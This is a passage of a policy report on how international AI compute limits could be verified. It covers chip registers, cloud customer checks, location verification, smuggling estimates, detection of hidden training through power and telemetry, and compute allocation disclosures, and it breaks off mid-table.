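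How much work a register takes depends on the smallest cluster it covers. The treaty proposals that set a threshold would start monitoring or licensing clusters at 16, about 100 or about 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Most hold ordinary computers and would not need to be registered, but someone would have to confirm that.

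### Identity checks on cloud customers

A list of chip owners would miss much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, because they rent most of their compute. Cloud providers would therefore have to identify their customers, as banks do. Before renting out more than a set amount of compute, a provider would find out the customer's legal name, country and ultimate owner, check them against lists of barred parties, and ask what the compute is for. It would then report its largest customers to the regulator. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such checks, as does the consortium that Behrens and colleagues propose.

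A customer can get around the checks by using a shell company or splitting an order. If checks began at 5,000 chips, someone who wanted 10,000 could rent 2,500 from each of four providers without triggering a check. A register would show the combined total only if all providers recorded every customer, including small ones, under a common identifier. Some customers also rent out capacity to customers of their own, so the duty to check would have to apply to them too.

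Renting also weakens export controls, since a company barred from buying a chip can use one in another country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the annual US defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Providers could hardly comply without identifying their customers.

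### Reporting duties now in force

The compute thresholds now in force in the EU, California and South Korea apply to models, and none requires chip owners to list their hardware. The 2023 US executive order also covered large computing clusters, but it is no longer in force.

American export licences are closer to a register. An exporter who applies for one states where the chips will go and who will use them. The Commerce Department has a record of where licensed chips were supposed to go, but not of where they are later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, was meant to close that gap. As introduced, it would have required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in another place or with another user.

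### Working out a chip's location from signal delay

A regulator can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The greatest possible distance is

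d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres to the north. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A fast reply can therefore confirm that the chip is close to the server, but a slow reply proves very little. A regulator would need servers near all the places where chips are supposed to be, and even then could only establish the region a chip is in, not its address.

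Scher and Thiergart identified the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could put it in another device in Singapore, which would answer for a chip in China. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states. In 2024, they expected more secure designs to take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed with the chip in a case that destroys it if anyone tampers, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Technicians could add it to existing chips, but only if they could get to them.

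The check also doesn't identify the chip's user, so a chip in Malaysia that works all day for a customer in Shanghai would pass. A chip has to connect to the server to pass, so the rule has to treat a failure to connect as a reason to investigate.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The Chip Security Act would turn this kind of check into law. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced it in the House (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add a version to the annual defence bill.

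Huizenga's amendment gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, an on-site audit, or a statement by a trusted American company that it still controls the chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes, and the department could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed, since the department would have two years to study them and two more to act.

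The amendment also allows the Commerce Department to keep something close to a compute register, with the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. Rehman objects that the record is optional, although it would help to verify a treaty later. As the basis for an international standard, the record would also leave a large gap, because the amendment does not direct the department to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States, where most new compute ends up.

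The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days.

Chip companies have argued that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions that they could track chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

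Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool can infer which country or region a chip is in from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell, the newest generation, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

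Country-level checks therefore look feasible when the owner cooperates. But Nvidia's location feature is an optional software update, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, and a smuggler has good reason not to install it. Nobody has shown publicly that the checks work against a state that has the chip and wants to extract its key.

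### China's objection

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the charge that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a system. In July 2026, when Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

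Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the checking software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not which models it trains or what data it processes. Huizenga's amendment also includes a clause specifying that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder the chip. The clause does not ban kill switches, and a later Congress could change it.

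These replies are correct that a location check does not need the power to stop a chip, but they do not settle whether China can trust the software. A Chinese buyer has to trust that code from an American company, under orders from the American government, does only what its makers say it does. American officials would be unlikely to accept a compulsory location check from Beijing on the same terms.

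An international standard would need a check that both sides could inspect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose open hardware designs and monitoring devices vetted by both sides. They also list an unsolved problem that affects the whole idea, which is that engineers lack a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Until they have one, rivals can more easily agree on physical inspections, because an inspector can count chips without trusting any code inside them.

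### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling is the best available test of how well governments can now track chips, and the results are poor. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. Later evidence suggests otherwise. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to an NBC story relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

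At the H100's release price of about $34,000, that sum would buy at most 74,000 chips, and in practice fewer, because servers contain other expensive parts. One alleged scheme could therefore account for up to a quarter of Epoch AI's low estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is 290,000 H100-equivalents. The high estimate is 1.6 million, more than five times as large, which suggests how little is known about the size of this trade.

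The Commerce Department's export control bureau has very few staff and little money for investigations that span many countries and companies. Transformer describes a crackdown under those conditions as almost impossible. Location checks would give the bureau a list of chips that had not responded, which it could investigate first. The checks would do little about chips already smuggled, because the first requirement in Huizenga's amendment applies to chips when they leave the country or change hands abroad.

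### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for inspectors: keeping registered chips within the rules, registering new chips, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They ask what happens to each task as the limit falls, which it must if algorithms keep improving.

Keeping registered chips within the rules gets more expensive but remains possible. Inspectors know where the chips are, and if all other checks leave them in doubt, the operator can cut the power to the building. Registering new chips also remains possible because so few firms can make them. In the worst case, the parties could halt production at any plant they could not track. A secret plant for leading AI chips is not feasible today, and even a less advanced plant would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

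Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because searchers have to examine buildings that nobody has declared, and there is less to look for at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as long as nobody is trying to hide them, sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts.

The reason is that a site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a large array of cooling towers or chillers. In America, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of them stands out on a satellite image. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket.

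The table lists their findings and how long each site, at 40 per cent utilisation, would take to reach three of the limits in the treaty proposals.

| H100-equivalents | Visibility without concealment | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to detect | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
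| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the treaty. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a site just too small to notice would need about eight years to break the rule, which would give inspectors time to learn of it in other ways. Under the strictest proposal, which sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site would need three days. Inspectors would have to find sites the size of a shipping container, which no method of observing buildings from outside can do.

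Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, because an owner can suppress or disguise some of the signs that searchers rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 would reach even the 10²⁷ limit in ten months.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin and comes mostly from one open research project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic. They thought searching for data centres might work if the sites that mattered held more than 50,000 chips,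 and they preferred to track the chips themselves.

### What the untraced chips show

Ownership records offer another way to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

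They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would draw about a gigawatt, and nobody could plausibly hide it at a single site. The same chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 each, at the edge of what satellites can detect. But the number is not evidence that any such site exists, because a chip without a known owner may belong to a university, a bank or a small cloud company that never announced its purchase.

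The bound is also uncertain because the world total is an estimate, and an error of 5 per cent would amount to another million chips. Knowing who owns a chip does not prove that it is where it should be, since a company can buy chips openly and pass them on to a smuggler.

Tracing the chips' owners is also much easier than finding the buildings that house them. The Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used linked only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres. Coverage has improved since, but even on Epoch AI's highest estimate of coverage for December 2026, the database would miss a fifth of the world's working AI capacity. Governments could do better with powers that Epoch AI lacks, such as access to electricity bills, customs records and sales ledgers.

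People are probably a better source than satellites for finding the remaining undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and put more weight on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A large hidden cluster needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A small site in a state that punishes informers severely would be the hardest to find this way.

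Hidden chips would be much easier to find if registration began early. If every new chip is registered, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the agreement, and the hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out. Each year without a register adds that year's production to the stock that inspectors would eventually have to trace.

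## Checking what declared chips are used for

An inspector can learn from a register that a building holds 50,000 AI chips, but not what the chips are computing. A developer can train a useful model and an illegal one on the same hardware. Only the code and data differ, and operators are least willing to show those. Companies have trade secrets to protect, defence ministries have military secrets, and under a treaty the inspector may work for a rival state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, gave the first detailed answer to this problem.

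According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it follows the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The last is the hardest to establish, because an operator can accurately describe nine-tenths of what its chips do and use the remaining capacity to train a forbidden model.

### Inspectors and cameras

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would send inspectors into data centres, and five would install tamper-proof cameras. Inspectors can follow cables and see whether a machine is running. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately, and argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

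A cabinet of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. People and cameras alone can confirm that chips are off, but not what running chips are doing. Under the strict treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, operators would switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This approach is reliable but very expensive. Switching off 50,000 H100s would idle about $1.7 billion of hardware at the chip's release price, so operators have good reason to want methods that let lawful work continue.

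### Re-running samples of declared work

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a copy of the model weights in its memory at random moments. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. The operator keeps the weights, and the inspector later collects the hash. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals.

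The inspector then picks a few stretches of the transcript and repeats the training in each, from one saved copy of the weights to the next. Shavit proposed checking samples because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. If the results match and the snapshot from the chip fits the transcript, the transcript is probably true. It shows how much compute the run took, what kind of data went in and how capable the model became.

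The inspector does not have to visit every chip either. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from a forbidden run. To find at least one such snapshot with probability p, the inspector must check about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would keep about 3,900 of them busy for 30 days at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the busy chips will hold one by the end of the month, and q is about 3.7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the inspector needs to check 62 chips a month. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the number rises to about 6,300.

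Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would need about ten times as many inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. These figures for chip inspections apply to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from the lawful first half of such a run would not show a violation.

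Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and several remain, including forgery. The re-running test comes from research on proving who owns a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fake transcripts that passed it. Requiring operators to commit to their data before training starts would make faking harder, but this does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or modelling the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

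There has been more progress on exact matching. Shavit expected hardware noise to make repeated runs diverge, so inspectors would have to accept approximate matches, which could hide unreported changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this noise is not random, at least for inference. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip handles together. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed, unmodified inference software gave results identical to the last bit, except for the software for some compressed models, where the order of additions depended on timing.

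An operator would have to record one extra number per step, the batch size, to make its inference checkable in this way. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not always need the same hardware. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the computational overhead of such emulation at around 10,000 times, so an inspector could use it only on tiny samples. Nobody has yet shown the same exactness for a large training run.

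### Keeping secrets during an inspection

A re-run needs the operator's weights and data, which the inspector must not see. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the files, the cluster checks them against the hashes and repeats the sampled training, and the inspector learns only whether the check succeeded.

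Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could guard such a cluster. The inspector's side supplies and runs the machines, so the operator cannot rig the test. The operator's side controls the room. It blocks cables and radio signals, watches the staff at work and searches them for storage devices as they leave. It also limits how much information may come out, for example to a pass or fail result, which reveals very little.

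Confidential computing could do the same job with fewer guards. It is a chip feature that runs an agreed program on data neither side can read. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions.

Physical visits pose a similar problem, and arms control offers some practical answers. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with escorts from the state they inspect. An operator that does not want foreigners in its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

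### Recording network traffic

A secretly trained model is of little use unless the model or its answers leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting recording devices on all the data cables between a data centre and the outside world. The devices hash everything that passes in either direction. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where re-running the declared model shows whether it gave those answers.

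The sample of records can be small. If a share x of the records is false, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however much traffic the site carries.

Each side would suspect the other of tampering with the devices, so the design uses optical splitters, passive parts that divide a beam of light, to let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. This means the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design has not yet been tested, and it does not prevent secret training inside the building. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out.

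Devices on the links between chips would reveal more, because chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training. But those links are often proprietary or part of the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues conclude that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

Inspectors could restrict the traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link is fast enough for text to and from users, but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Five of the eight treaty proposals include such a limit. It requires physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see any code. A group of 128 chips could still train a small model, so the limit suits a treaty that bans only large runs.

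### Reading the chips' own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such readings can reveal training. They recorded nine kinds of reading every second on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data centre chip. The workloads were 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised, 40 kinds of inference, and 19 others, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining (a table in the paper lists 16). The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours.

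A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. The recordings contain no weights or data, and collecting them does not slow the chip. An earlier method that used more detailed measurements added at least 1,200 per cent to running time.

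Accuracy fell when the operator tried to hide what the chips were used for. It averaged 95.2 per cent on disguises new to the program, or 92.2 per cent including disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the program. On the hardest cases it ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. The low end is the more useful figure for a treaty, because a determined cheat would look for the best disguise and use it.

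The other weakness is that the operator's own software reads the sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false values. This matters less when a cloud company checks its customers, who do not control the hardware. A state that owns both the chips and the software could invent the readings, unless the chips had tamper protections that do not exist yet.

### Measuring power on one chip

Using the inspector's own meter avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The clearest sign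 of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after letting it practise on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so this result is little evidence of how well the program would detect new disguises. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

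For a treaty inspector, putting one meter on a large data centre's electricity supply would be much cheaper than clamping a probe to every chip, if the signal is still readable there.

### Measuring power for a whole site, in simulation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a simulation to study whether training can be detected from a datacentre's power draw. In a large training run, the chips compute at high power, exchange results at lower power and start again about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests come and go.

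The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, which defeats simple tests that look for one fixed frequency. One such test detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Their detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

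Against the best of eight ways to hide a run, the detector missed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, it caught at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small training tests, this method needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A developer hiding a run that needed 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have to use between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would deter a company more than a determined state.

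Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real AI data centre, so all the power data in this study came from a mathematical model. They took much of the model from earlier work on electricity grids and devised the part covering inference themselves. They did not model an operator who interferes heavily with the site's power supply. The detector also responds to any rhythm at the right frequency, so other machinery could set it off.

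### How much work a power meter can miss

Checking compliance with a limit in FLOP requires measuring how much computation took place, which is a different task from recognising training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found only a loose link between energy use and the amount of arithmetic. One operation took anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. The values being multiplied changed the energy used by a further factor of nearly two.

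An inspector who reads only the meter has to accept any total that honest work could explain. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because it counts capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. This worst case assumes that everything favours the cheat, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strongest extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the worst-case bound fell to 0.059 of capacity.

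If the same fraction, 0.059, held for a site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days, but it would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷. Power meters with strong extra checks could therefore support a high compute limit, but not the low ones in the strictest treaty proposals.

### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

The experiments on recognising training looked for signs of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart had instead suggested recording what permitted work looks like on a chip and investigating anything that looks different, so that the inspector does not need to anticipate every way of disguising forbidden work.

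*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor was trained only on idle time and declared inference. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is the best result so far against disguised training, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheating did not adapt to the monitor.

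The method depends on a complete and uncorrupted recording of permitted work. If the recording omits a lawful activity, the monitor can sound an alarm almost constantly during that activity. When Kimpson left idle time out, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test for this by running a training job of their own, but the test does not expose every bad recording, so they would need close control over how the operator makes the recording.

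| Study | Evidence | Main result | When the operator hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine real chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One real H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (site power) | Simulated data centre | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day |
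| Kimpson and colleagues (amount of work) | Real A100s | Energy per operation varies 25-fold | At least 0.41 of capacity can stay hidden |
| Kimpson | One real H200, tiny model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught |

None of these studies measured a real data centre. The largest real set-up had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. A whole site's use might be easier to identify, because so many chips work in step, or harder, because cooling equipment and other customers' work blur the signal. A company could settle much of this by letting researchers put a meter on one working site.

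### False accusations

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when inspectors check many runs. At 0.1 per cent, the best rate in these studies, 10,000 lawful runs would produce 10 false alarms. If the inspectors also checked 10 secret runs and caught 87 per cent of them, they would have about 19 alarms in total. Just over half would be false, so a government accused on that evidence could plausibly deny the accusation.

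The other rates are less favourable. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent would produce 306 false alarms from 10,000 lawful runs. A stricter setting would lower that number but miss more training. A 1 per cent rate for each five-minute observation means about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours is for a single chip, and if it held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 alarms a day.

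An alarm should therefore lead to a second check before any accusation. If a separate test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has to confirm each alarm, the expected number of false accusations falls from 10 to 0.1. But if the second test catches only 90 per cent of the real violations that the first one flags, the combined detection rate drops from 87 to 78 per cent.

This calculation works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. A lawful scientific job with a pattern of activity like that of AI training might set off both a meter on the chip and a meter on the building, so the second alarm would add almost no evidence. Re-running the declared work or talking to the staff would be a better second check.

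### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues based their design on this need for independence. It has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it checks declared chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | A rival may not trust the chip, and flaws are hard to fix later |
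| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with re-running | Meters estimate the total work, and re-runs confirm the declared part | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie well |
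| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

In the third layer, re-runs and power meters can fill each other's gaps. A re-run can prove that declared work took place, but it cannot rule out other work. A power meter measures the power used by everything the site did, without identifying the work. An inspector with both can subtract the power used by the declared work from the site's total and ask about the remainder. The measurements on A100s suggest that this remainder would be very uncertain unless the inspector added more checks.

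If the layers really are independent, three that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But each layer also produces false alarms, so a treaty would need rules for what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification. A focused investigation could follow, then more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster and, finally, partial penalties.

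Some layers are less independent than they appear in the table. For example, chip records and chip telemetry depend on the same manufacturer. The three layers that rely on people are valuable because they do not depend on the hardware. An engineer who helped disguise a training run knows about it even if the hardware checks miss it.

### Limits built into chips

The methods described so far mostly detect violations, but chips could also help prevent them. With offline licensing, each chip has an allowance of computation. When the allowance is used up, the chip slows down or stops until its owner enters a new licence with a valid digital signature. This method does not need an internet connection, and chips in a hidden data centre would become useless once their allowance ran out.

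A more ambitious idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), uses a sealed secure processor beside the AI chip, like the one proposed for location checks. This processor can compare the chip's memory with the declared workload, count operations and control which other chips it may connect to. Treaty parties could change the rules by updating the processor's software, without replacing the hardware.

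*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a licensing design that would spread up to 10,000 tiny security blocks over a chip and take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Making such hardware secure is harder than fitting it on the chip. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. A flaw in finished silicon usually can't be removed. They estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many leading AI chips.

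*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues against requiring perfect protection for chips. Chips could instead show when someone has tampered with them, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. That would be enough for a treaty with regular inspections, since a broken seal is itself a violation, but not for a chip that nobody inspects, because a seal does not prevent tampering.

Whoever issues the licences can also shut down another country's AI industry, which may be a bigger obstacle to offline licensing than the engineering. Four of the eight treaty proposals include some form of kill switch, but fewer include offline licensing. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the operator's own designated chips issue the licences while the inspector monitors all communication with them. The inspector learns how much compute the operator has licensed but cannot refuse a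 licence. Rival states could accept this version more easily, but it lacks the automatic stop.

### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Cloud companies could also start checking their customers' workloads with telemetry and billing records, much of which they already collect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as ready for use, along with power metering, which shows roughly how heavily a site is being used. A cap on links between groups of chips may be the most practical early tool for a treaty between rivals, because it relies on equipment that inspectors can see.

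Other methods need engineering and trials more than new science. They include the network recording device, trusted clusters and power meters that can detect training. Published work on them covers designs or small tests, and the next step is a pilot at a working data centre. Engineers still have to design and test the FlexHEG processor.

Secure metering and licensing inside the chip will take longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips have the feature. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. There is no comparable timetable for re-running training to catch a state that is willing to forge its records, because nobody yet has a method that takes little compute and is hard to fool.

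## Reporting how AI developers divide their compute

Physical checks can sometimes show that a chip was training a model, but not whether the company wanted to study deception or to beat a competitor. Many people who want to slow AI down would restrict only the work that makes models more capable, and leave companies free to serve customers and do safety research. This approach, which its supporters call "pacing", requires measuring how much compute goes to each purpose.

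A verified compute allocation disclosure is a regular, audited report of the share of its compute that an AI developer uses for each purpose. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed these disclosures in November 2026. Lifland (2026) gave the reasons for them in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) explained how they would work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and the group published the plan on its blog the next day (Larsen and Dean 2026).

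### The four steps

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip type, the time, the number of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and who started the job. It also records some details that depend on the kind of work.

| Type of job | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
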